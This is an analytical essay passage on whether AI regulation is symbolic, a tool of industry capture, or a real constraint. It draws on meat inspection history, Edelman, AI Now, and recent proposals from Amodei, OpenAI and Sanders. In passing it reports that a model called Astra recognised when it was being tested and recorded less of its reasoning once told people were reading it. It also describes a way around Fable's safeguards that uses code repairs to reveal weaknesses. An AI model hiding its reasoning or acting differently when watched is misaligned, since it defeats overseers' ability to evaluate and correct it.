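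Employers responded to this uncertainty by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening special offices, training staff and setting up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as good practice until most large employers had them. When an employee sued, judges increasingly treated the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked. That gave other employers a reason to adopt the same procedures. Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes largely from the organisations it is supposed to control.

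A company's procedures can become valuable as a legal defence. Under two 1998 Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment, an employer can in some cases avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint system.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns of the same problem in AI and calls it "legitimacy-washing". A company might publish its policies and hold consultations that change nothing. This is a form of symbolic compliance, which means adopting documents, offices and procedures that satisfy a rule without changing the conduct it targets.

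Californian legislators have considered a more direct route to legal protection in a bill called SB 813. As it stood in spring 2025, the bill would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a shield against civil lawsuits, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Judges took decades to develop the deference that Lauren Edelman described, and that version of the bill would have created something similar at once. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed SB 813 in September 2026. By then, according to his *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the bill set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. Outside assessors would leave companies less room to define compliance for themselves, provided the assessors did not depend on those companies for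 business.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had established standard reviews and documents, but they had little authority over products, and their procedures often failed to change what the company built. They had more success when they could present a change as a response to regulation. The limited effect of the procedures partly supports Lauren Edelman's account, but the interviews also suggest that a law can strengthen employees who want to change a product, even if it mainly requires paperwork.

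### Meat inspection before *The Jungle*

Kolko used federal meat inspection as one of his main examples. By the 1880s a few companies in Chicago, above all Armour, Swift and Morris, were shipping refrigerated meat across the United States and to Europe. Critics called them the Beef Trust. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) traces the companies' part in the inspection laws. Patrick Newman, a fellow of the pro-free-market Mises Institute, considers the laws favours to the large packers.

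The packers first lost their customers' trust abroad. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and the parasite that causes trichinosis. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The packers hesitated to ask for federal inspection because it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They supported it once they saw they could present it as an extra guarantee, and by the end of the decade they wanted taxpayers to fund it.

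The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 gave them most of this. It required federal inspection of exports, allowed it for meat sold between states, and made taxpayers cover the cost. Several countries lifted their bans, and exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. That fits the idea that a government guarantee can restore customers' trust in a whole industry. But Germany kept protecting its own producers, and after almost twenty years exports were still below their 1881 level. A growing population or lower prices could also explain part of the rise.

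Inspection also cost the packers money, because they lost any carcass that inspectors condemned as diseased, while smaller firms outside the system could still sell diseased meat. The large packers responded by secretly selling condemned meat in the United States, and Congress introduced penalties for this in 1895. The inspections were evidently more than symbolic, since the packers tried to evade them.

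### The Meat Inspection Act of 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared in February 1906. Sinclair, a socialist, wanted to expose the treatment of workers in the Chicago packing houses, but the meat horrified readers. He described poisoned rats on the meat, workers falling into cooking vats and inspectors who overlooked diseased animals. By one estimate, more than a million people had read the book by the end of the year, and meat sales fell.

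Federal meat inspection was fifteen years old when Sinclair's The Jungle was published in 1906. If a visible law calms the public, this one's effect had either worn off or never been strong. The novel portrayed the inspectors as careless, which made the inspection system part of the scandal, so the packers could no longer answer the public's fears by pointing to the existing law.

In May 1906 the Senate passed a much tougher bill by Senator Albert Beveridge. The packers then drafted a replacement with two allies who controlled the House agriculture committee. Newman describes the main differences between the two bills, which show what the packers were willing to accept.

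| Issue | Beveridge's bill | What the large packers wanted | The act of June 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for inspection | The packers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Which meat inspectors must check | Meat for export and for sale between states | The same, so that smaller companies would also face inspection | Meat for export and for sale between states |
| Sanitary standards | The Department of Agriculture could impose them | "Reasonable" standards that also applied to smaller companies | The department's experts set mandatory standards |

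Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris, spoke for the packers at the House hearings. He had no objection to as many inspectors as the government wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller companies had a great advantage because they paid nothing for inspection and lost no condemned meat. J. Ogden Armour, who ran Armour & Company, wrote that federal inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy" on the company's products.

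Armour's remark was about customers' trust, and Wilson's complaint was about competitors' costs. The packers wanted the law to provide both kinds of protection, so their support for it cannot show which mattered more to them.

### Who wanted meat inspection, and who benefited

Kolko wrote that the packers "were warm friends of regulation", especially when it mostly affected their many small competitors. Newman thinks this exaggerates their enthusiasm. Reformers and politicians started the campaign for the 1906 act, and the packers supported it only after changing the terms. They also did not lobby for a government-enforced cartel, even though their private cartels had failed. One they formed in 1891 broke down when a new company, Cudahy, undercut it. Another collapsed by 1896 because its members cheated and another newcomer refused to join. These failures fit Kolko's claim that businesses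 could not control their markets privately, but they do not show that the packers turned to the state for that reason.

In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, Libecap (1992) finds that the 1891 act and the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, both partly reflected fear of the Chicago packers. Cheap refrigerated beef was putting local slaughterhouses out of business, and farmers worried about having to sell their livestock to a few large buyers. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, a page with a strong free-market slant, quotes Libecap as finding no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time. Kolko and Libecap both doubt that public health explains the inspection laws, but Kolko emphasises the packers' gains and Libecap their rivals' fears.

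Other economic historians think the health problem was real. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024) summarises research by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found that the major packers frequently sold diseased meat. Customers could not easily tell, so packers had little reason to worry about their reputations. Olmstead and Rhode also estimated that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, produced benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost. This estimate supports federal control of animal disease in general but does not measure what the 1906 act did for people who bought meat.

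Newman counts a law as a favour to an industry if companies lobbied for it to benefit themselves and it then benefited them while harming the public. The packers' campaign over who would pay meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the meat was already safe enough. Newman thinks it was, because Americans cooked their meat thoroughly and the Department of Agriculture's investigators accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation. If Olmstead and Rhode are right about diseased meat, the packers could have gained from a law that also protected the public.

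None of this shows that the 1906 act restored meat sales. Sales might have recovered anyway as readers forgot the book. A better test would compare inspected meat with meat that was exempt from federal inspection because it never crossed a state line. If the act reassured customers, sales of inspected meat should have recovered faster.

### AI Now's argument against weak laws

In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and called for federal transparency rules. Three leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of technology companies, welcomed his opposition but worried about his alternative. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued that a weak federal law, one that required basic disclosures and stopped the states from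 demanding more, could be as harmful as no law because it would "legitimize the AI industry's behavior".

Much of the harm in this example would come from preemption. If Congress required disclosures without preempting state law, California could still pass a stricter law the next year. But the authors also worry about who sets the terms of the debate, because stronger proposals look extreme once a weak one is seen as the sensible middle ground.

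Proponents of this view cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation, whereas many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology. Microsoft backed the milder option, but showing that this law prevented a ban would also require evidence that Washington's legislators would otherwise have passed one.

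Brennan and colleagues support some kinds of regulation. They call disclosure necessary and urgent, and they also want testing before release, limits on the collection of personal data, stronger antitrust enforcement, and bans on the worst uses of AI. Because they would welcome a strong law, their argument is easier to test than a theory that every law serves the industry.

The fight over SB 1047 complicates this view. The AI Now Institute describes that 2024 bill as a narrow set of documentation and review requirements for the largest companies, yet much of the industry fought hard against it. If narrow laws mainly help the industry by making it look responsible, companies should have welcomed this one. They may have thought the bill would constrain them more than AI Now's description suggests. Or they may have had less need by then for laws that reassured the public, because politicians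 had become more hostile to regulation. AI Now favours this second explanation, noting that Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and that OpenAI was lobbying against a safety provision fifteen months later. If that is right, the industry's support for regulation should rise and fall with the political pressure on companies.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine an earlier stage, when companies hope to avoid a binding law. They argue that voluntary safety work can help companies do so, and compare it to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

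Their clearest example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe such tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also describe the science of testing as too new for detailed laws. Anthropic made the second point about SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI told the US government something similar in 2023. Governments and universities then work to improve the tests, partly with money from the companies. This makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for leaving safety to voluntary policies that rely on them.

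Both claims about testing could be true, because a test may be good enough to justify caution about one model and still be too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge also accept that these techniques may protect people. Their argument concerns voluntary measures, so it is not direct evidence that weak statutes protect the industry. It is more relevant when a legislature makes a voluntary measure mandatory, as California did when it required the safety frameworks that the major developers already published.

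A weak law could also do harm without reassuring anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. A weak minimum that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The model does not include public anger, so a decline in safety after a weak law would not by itself show that Murray Edelman or AI Now was right.

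### Regulation as a licence to operate

Business people sometimes say that, besides legal permits, a company needs a "licence to operate", meaning enough public acceptance to carry on. AI companies have argued that regulation can help them earn that acceptance. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress without preventing disasters. It also argued that voluntary safety policies would not be enough, because society would want reassurance that companies were keeping their promises.

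An invented example shows what such reassurance could be worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious AI accident and, without an existing law, a 50% chance that legislators respond with a ban that costs the industry $200 billion. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $200 billion, or $10 billion a year. If a moderate law cut the chance of a ban after an accident to 20%, the expected loss would fall to $4 billion a year, so the industry would gain from any such law that cost it less than $6 billion a year.

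In the example so far, the law prevents no accidents. If it also reduced the yearly chance of one from 10% to 8%, the industry's expected loss would fall a little further, to $3.2 billion. With these numbers, most of the industry's gain comes from the milder reaction, while the public's gain in safety comes entirely from fewer accidents. A law could therefore greatly benefit the industry while doing very little for everyone else.

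Anthropic recognised part of this problem in its 2024 post, noting that companies could satisfy a law that required only transparency by declaring very weak safety practices. It therefore wanted regulation that also gave companies reasons to adopt effective practices. AI Now makes the same criticism of disclosure rules but does not trust the companies to design the remedy.

When the eighteen months ended in April 2026, California and New York had passed their laws, but Congress had not passed one. In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. It looks like the kind of severe law that companies might hope to avoid, and the two state laws did not stop them from proposing it. But the bill has not passed, and milder laws may still affect how many legislators vote for it.

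Anthropic's own proposals have become stricter since 2024. Amodei has attributed the early difficulty of regulating AI to what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, a system it compared to aircraft testing. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, included evaluators who could not block a release. A company that only wanted to look regulated would have little reason to offer the government the power to block releases, unless it expected Congress to refuse.

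OpenAI makes a somewhat different argument. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it, and he described safeguards as part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption. His "policy window" is the time left to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. He did not argue that a law now would spare companies a harsher one after a disaster. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* (Goldman, 2026) reported in April that some critics saw OpenAI's earlier policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

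Lehane wants the safety rules to cover only the few frontier laboratories. If Congress followed that advice and the rules increased trust in AI, small companies would share the benefit without the cost of complying. Under the competition argument, the reverse would happen.

Abiri also wants regulation to make AI more legitimate, but starts from the people subject to its power. On this account, AI is legitimate if they widely believe that those who control it have the right to do so. Safety alone cannot create that belief, because people may accept that a system works well and still ask who gave a private company the authority to decide what it will and won't say. Similarly, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions fairer but cannot explain why Meta's leaders should have so much control over public debate.

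Abiri distinguishes two ways law can help. "Thin" legality means rules are public, stable and consistently applied. This can increase acceptance fairly quickly, and a survey in China found this effect even for online censorship. But the effect is fragile if people come to think the rules are just for show. "Thick" legality means people can also recognise the rules as their own. Legislatures or other trusted public bodies write the rules and explain the reasons for them, and anyone affected can challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer. An AI company would have to give up some control to gain this kind of legitimacy, so thick legality would both stabilise and constrain it.

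Lehane and AI Now can agree that a visible law may make people more willing to accept AI. They differ over whether that acceptance would be deserved, which depends on what the law makes companies do. Polls and experiments can't settle that question because they only measure whether trust rises.

### What the view must predict

Someone could defend this view against any evidence, so it gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. A defender could say that a weak law from Congress reassured the public while barely constraining the industry, that a strong law saved the industry from its own recklessness, or, if Congress passed nothing, that the industry did not need protecting.

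Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the symbolic theory describes AI law correctly. If a weak law is 80% likely under both this theory and its rival, seeing one should leave the observer at 50%. Now suppose public pressure is 80% likely to fall after a weak law under the symbolic theory and 20% likely under the rival. If pressure falls, the observer should move to 80%, because 0.5 × 0.8 is four times 0.5 × 0.2. If it doesn't, the observer should move to 20%.

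The different versions of the view therefore need predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Version | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political capitalism | Leading companies seek the law, and their business becomes more predictable afterwards | Companies accept the law only under pressure, and their uncertainty grows |
| Symbolic reassurance | Public pressure falls although companies have not changed their conduct | Pressure continues, or falls only after conduct improves |
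| Legal endogeneity | Judges and regulators accept companies' own procedures as proof of compliance | They check whether the procedures work and penalise those that don't |
| AI Now's argument | Weak laws make stronger ones less likely | Weak laws lead to stronger ones |
| Licence to operate | After an accident, places with a credible law respond more mildly | They respond as harshly as places without one |

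Researchers would have to decide which laws are weak before they look at the results. The repeal test can help, since a law that does not bind companies is weak, however large its fines. They would also need a time limit, because almost any law will eventually be followed by a period of calm or a scandal.

Researchers could separate this view from the competition argument by comparing the largest AI companies with small ones that a law exempts, before and after the law passes. If the law calms customers and investors, the exempt companies should also find it easier to raise money and sell their products. If only the largest companies benefit, protection from competitors is the more likely explanation. Other news about AI would affect both groups, however.

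The history of meat inspection counts against the prediction that weak laws block stronger ones. In 1891 Congress created an inspection system that was optional for meat sold between states. It added penalties in 1895 and made inspection mandatory in 1906. But the packers kept their subsidy throughout, as Murray Edelman would have expected of an organised group.

California provides a first, limited test for AI. Its legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, and by September 2026 it had passed four more AI bills that OpenAI supported. One of them would regulate AI auditors, and SB 813 would help establish independent assessments of AI risks. Legislators evidently did not lose interest after passing the first law. But AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which may have created new pressure that hid any calming effect. SB 53 also left later legislatures free to add stricter rules, so it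 did not test AI Now's main fear, which is that a weak federal law would take that freedom away.

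## The view that regulation can impose real limits

Amodei, Sanders and Sacks disagree about most of AI policy, including whether limits on frontier developers are worth having, but all three expect a strict law to slow those developers down. Sanders wants a law to stop the most advanced work, and Amodei wants one to slow it. Sacks opposes such laws partly because he thinks they would hold American companies back.

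### The public interest and degrees of capture

An older view than Stigler's is that governments regulate to correct market failures. Economists call this the public-interest account and often trace it to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A factory owner pays for coal but not for cleaning the soot off the neighbours' houses, so the factory produces more smoke than it would if the owner paid for both. Similarly, an AI developer keeps the revenue from a risky model while other people bear much of the harm.

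*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

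The public-interest account explains why a good law would help, but not why legislators would pass one. Stigler's followers thought they usually wouldn't. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss accepted that industries influence regulators, but argued that researchers had often alleged capture on weak evidence. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately helped to cause the shift. Sacks's charge against Amodei cannot yet meet this standard because it is a prediction about a law that Congress has not passed.

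Carpenter and Moss also treated capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a testing law costs $3 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion of harm without interference. If lobbying weakens the law until it prevents only $5 billion, the public is still $2 billion better off than with no law. They called this weak capture, and repealing the law would lose that remaining benefit. If the law prevents only $2 billion of harm, the capture is strong, and repeal makes sense because the law costs more than the harm it prevents.

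They thought good design could prevent much of this. For example, one chapter of their book looks at publicly funded representatives who argue for consumers before insurance regulators. Such representatives address the imbalance Stigler described, in which companies have good reason to follow a regulator's work and individual customers don't.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar concern about AI. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he thinks regulation can change those incentives. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

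### Seven instruments, from disclosure to prohibition

Legislators have several ways to limit a developer. The table orders them by how directly they interfere with what a company does, from least to most. A ranking by cost would be different, since a large damages award could cost a company more than a short delay to a release.

| Instrument | What the company gives up | How it could evade the rule |
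|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy about its tests, policies and accidents | Publish vague reports or promise very little |
| Audit | Control over who examines its work | Choose a lenient auditor or restrict access |
| Liability | Money, after someone has suffered harm | Shift responsibility to customers by contract, or hold too few assets to pay |
| Waiting period | Early use of a new model, for example in research | Keep working with the previous model, or divide a large advance into small ones |
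| Power to block release | Sales of the model | Use the model internally, or train it to do well on the tests |
| Power to block training | The new model itself | Train abroad, or improve an existing model by other means |
| Prohibition | A whole line of work | Move abroad, work in secret, or dispute the definition |

Disclosure can influence a company only through the people who read what it publishes. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, values developers' risk reports because they often contain alarming or embarrassing details. But he doubts that a law could specify such a report tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate safety policy. The safety policy people admire may therefore not be the one a regulator can enforce. Having two documents does not prove bad faith, since a company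 may reasonably promise less when the state can fine it for breaking the promise.

Rodriguez worries that a bad audit result may have no consequences. The main developers already test their models before release and use outside testers, so a law that required only this would hardly constrain them. In his example from 2026, OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that people were reading it. OpenAI released Astra after the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

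Audits can also fail because the auditor depends on the company for business. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among factories in Gujarat, India. The factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The state's regulator could close a factory that broke the limits, so an honest report could have consequences.

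Frontier AI still has something like the older arrangement. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A law could copy Gujarat by having a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. But smoke is much easier to measure than a model's safety, and a truthful auditor may only be able to report, as Astra's testers did, that nobody knows whether the model is safe.

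Liability gives companies a reason to be careful but leaves them to choose the precautions. It works less well when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, a limitation the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that amount in expected damage.

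### How much a waiting period would slow

A waiting period stops one use of a model for a fixed time. The use that worries Amodei most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human help. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the company may still use models it considers safe for security and safety research.

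*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much superintelligence would be delayed if developers had to wait before using each new AI model for research. The estimates come from a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Raising Anthropic's wait from 14 days to the 60-day legal minimum in Amodei's plan would therefore add 89 days.

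In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make models safer. A delay of 126 days is about a third of one year. That estimate depends on the forecasting model, and progress could be slower or faster than forecast. But whatever the exact numbers, a wait delays progress by less than its full length if research can continue on an almost equally good model.

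The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the race for superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's plan to mean slowing to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), though he thinks the driver should stop the car.

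### The power to block a model

Blocking a release deprives a company of revenue, so the company has good reason to satisfy whoever can block it. The White House showed in 2026 that this power can be strong even without a law written for it. As Mowshowitz reported in *AI #167*, the White House vetoed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access to a model called Mythos. In June it used export controls to shut down two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

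The administration attributed the shutdown to a way around Fable's safeguards. Someone could ask the model to fix a piece of code, see which weaknesses it repaired, and work out how to attack the original. In *AI #173*, published on the seventh day of the shutdown, Mowshowitz objected that two older models could easily find the weaknesses in the demonstration, and that no company could remove this ability without making its model worse at writing secure code. If he is right, the government imposed a severe limit for a poor reason. The case supports both the claim that the state can restrain a frontier developer and the fear that officials will use that power badly.

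If a regulator blocks only a model's release, the developer can still use it internally, where it might help build a more dangerous one. A regulator with the power to block training could prevent that, though some work would continue. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model but is continuing small-scale research, according to Mynavi News. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is part of the burden a pause places on a company, as are any computers left idle.

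### What Amodei and OpenAI have proposed

Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that he had thought stricter laws at that stage would probably miss the real risks, but that the risks had since become clear enough for binding rules. He proposed compulsory outside testing for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

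Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to block or reverse a release to those four areas, and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The White House shut down Anthropic's two models within days of the essay.

By September Amodei had become worried about the speed of progress itself. He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the July break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet. His main new proposal was that outside evaluators should work permanently inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then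 agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Permanent evaluators could notice problems during training that a test of the finished model would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz considers this commitment excellent but writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

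The November essay proposes the strongest limits. Developers would have to assess risks before they start to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. Officials could stop any of these steps if the risk to society was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that had reached a given level of ability without the safety and security measures required at that level. The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, and the regulator could extend it. Amodei would keep existing liability and let states go further in most areas. The plan therefore includes every instrument in the table except a permanent prohibition.

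OpenAI's founders are harder to classify. In *People must remain in control of the future*, their memo of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Taken literally, a limit on capability is stricter than a safety test, because even a model that behaved perfectly could exceed it. VandeHei and Allen quote the founders' warning that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. But Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the limit and did not say who would enforce it or under what law, so it is unclear what OpenAI would have to give up.

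### The case for a ban

The bill by Sanders and Casar, which combines a permanent ban with a pause, would go further than any of these plans. After the pause had ended and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the company's business.

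A company could not treat that penalty as a routine expense, so it would have strong reason to argue about definitions. The wording could matter, because the sponsors' own descriptions of the bill differ. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as one that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A system that only equalled people at every task would meet the first definition but not the second. Both descriptions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, whatever its general ability.

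Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan would leave the main danger in place. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that judging models one at a time would work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Like Sacks, they are alleging capture, but for the opposite reason, since they fear that the rules would be too weak.

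Astra's test results support their point about measurement. But a permanent ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because officials would have to decide whether a system exceeds people in most domains, and a system that recognises tests might hide what it can do. A pause on all advanced development is easier to enforce if the law defines "advanced" by something officials can count, such as the computing power used in training. But such a pause would also stop harmless models.

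Amodei rejects a pause for different reasons. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, Amodei's main objection is about China, and if not, it rests on his confidence that developers can manage the risk.

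A ban has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who back the bill. But its political prospects are poor. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Slower work and competition with China

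Opponents of strict limits argue that they would slow AI developers too much. In August 2026 Sacks criticised a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for testing, as new drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win as a result.

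Amodei's June essay contains some of the best evidence for this complaint. He says drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and he fears that without reform, AI-designed medicines will overwhelm the system. He also accepts that regulation can discourage innovation and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Even a one-year delay would matter much more in AI than in most industries, since a model can be out of date by then. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also warn that slowing AI could postpone new cures and cheap robotic labour.

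The comparison with drugs has limits. Researchers spend much of the drug approval process waiting to see what happens to patients in trials, whereas testers can run a model thousands of times in a day. A regulator could also face a legal deadline. As Rodriguez points out, people could keep using today's models while developers waited to build stronger ones, so a limit on new training would not take away the benefits of existing models.

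China is the harder problem for supporters of American limits, because an American law cannot slow a company in Beijing. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their pace, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would use up about 70% of the American lead. Even some supporters of regulation worry about this. Mowshowitz wrote that an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's would be the worst option unless China took parallel action or the aim was to halt American development.

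Sacks used a government report on Chinese models to argue for light regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not dispute the report, but replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap for reasons other than too much AI regulation in the United States. This is a fair point about the past, since there was no strict federal law on frontier models, but it doesn't show how much such a law would hold back American developers in future.

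Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. If they are right, a safety law would shrink the lead only if it delayed American companies more than the chip controls delayed Chinese ones. A four-month delay for both, for example, would leave the lead intact.

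Others would include China in the limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which centres on joint regulation by the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years with elaborate methods to catch cheating, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Sacks also considers a global agreement very unlikely. The American and Chinese governments have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. China also has its own rules, but its security assessments for public chatbots do not limit how capable a company's models can become.

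### How a rule can slow everyone and still help incumbents

In the same August remarks, Sacks said that testing before release would slow American companies "horribly" and that it would become "pure regulatory capture". The two complaints are compatible, even though companies do not usually want to be slower, because a rule can slow an incumbent's rivals more than it slows the incumbent.

Suppose a leading American developer's models improve by 10 points a year on some measure of ability, a Chinese company's by 9 and a smaller American rival's by 8. A law requiring tests then slows the leader to 7 points a year and the smaller rival, which has less money for tests, to 3. The leader now pulls away from its American rival by 4 points a year instead of 2, which gives it some protection from domestic competition. But it falls behind the Chinese company by 2 points a year, where before it pulled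 ahead by 1.

If the law exempts the smaller rival, the rival keeps improving by 8 points a year and begins to catch up with the leader. The law then still slows the leader but no longer benefits it. Sacks's two complaints are therefore compatible only if the law covers the leader's rivals, or would cover them before they became a threat.

Some limits could hurt the leader most. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place could improve its models without a wait until it caught up with the leader. Such a law would narrow the gap between the leader and its closest competitors. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to any frontier model with a large gain in ability, which would spread the burden more evenly and give the leader less reason to oppose it.

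## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

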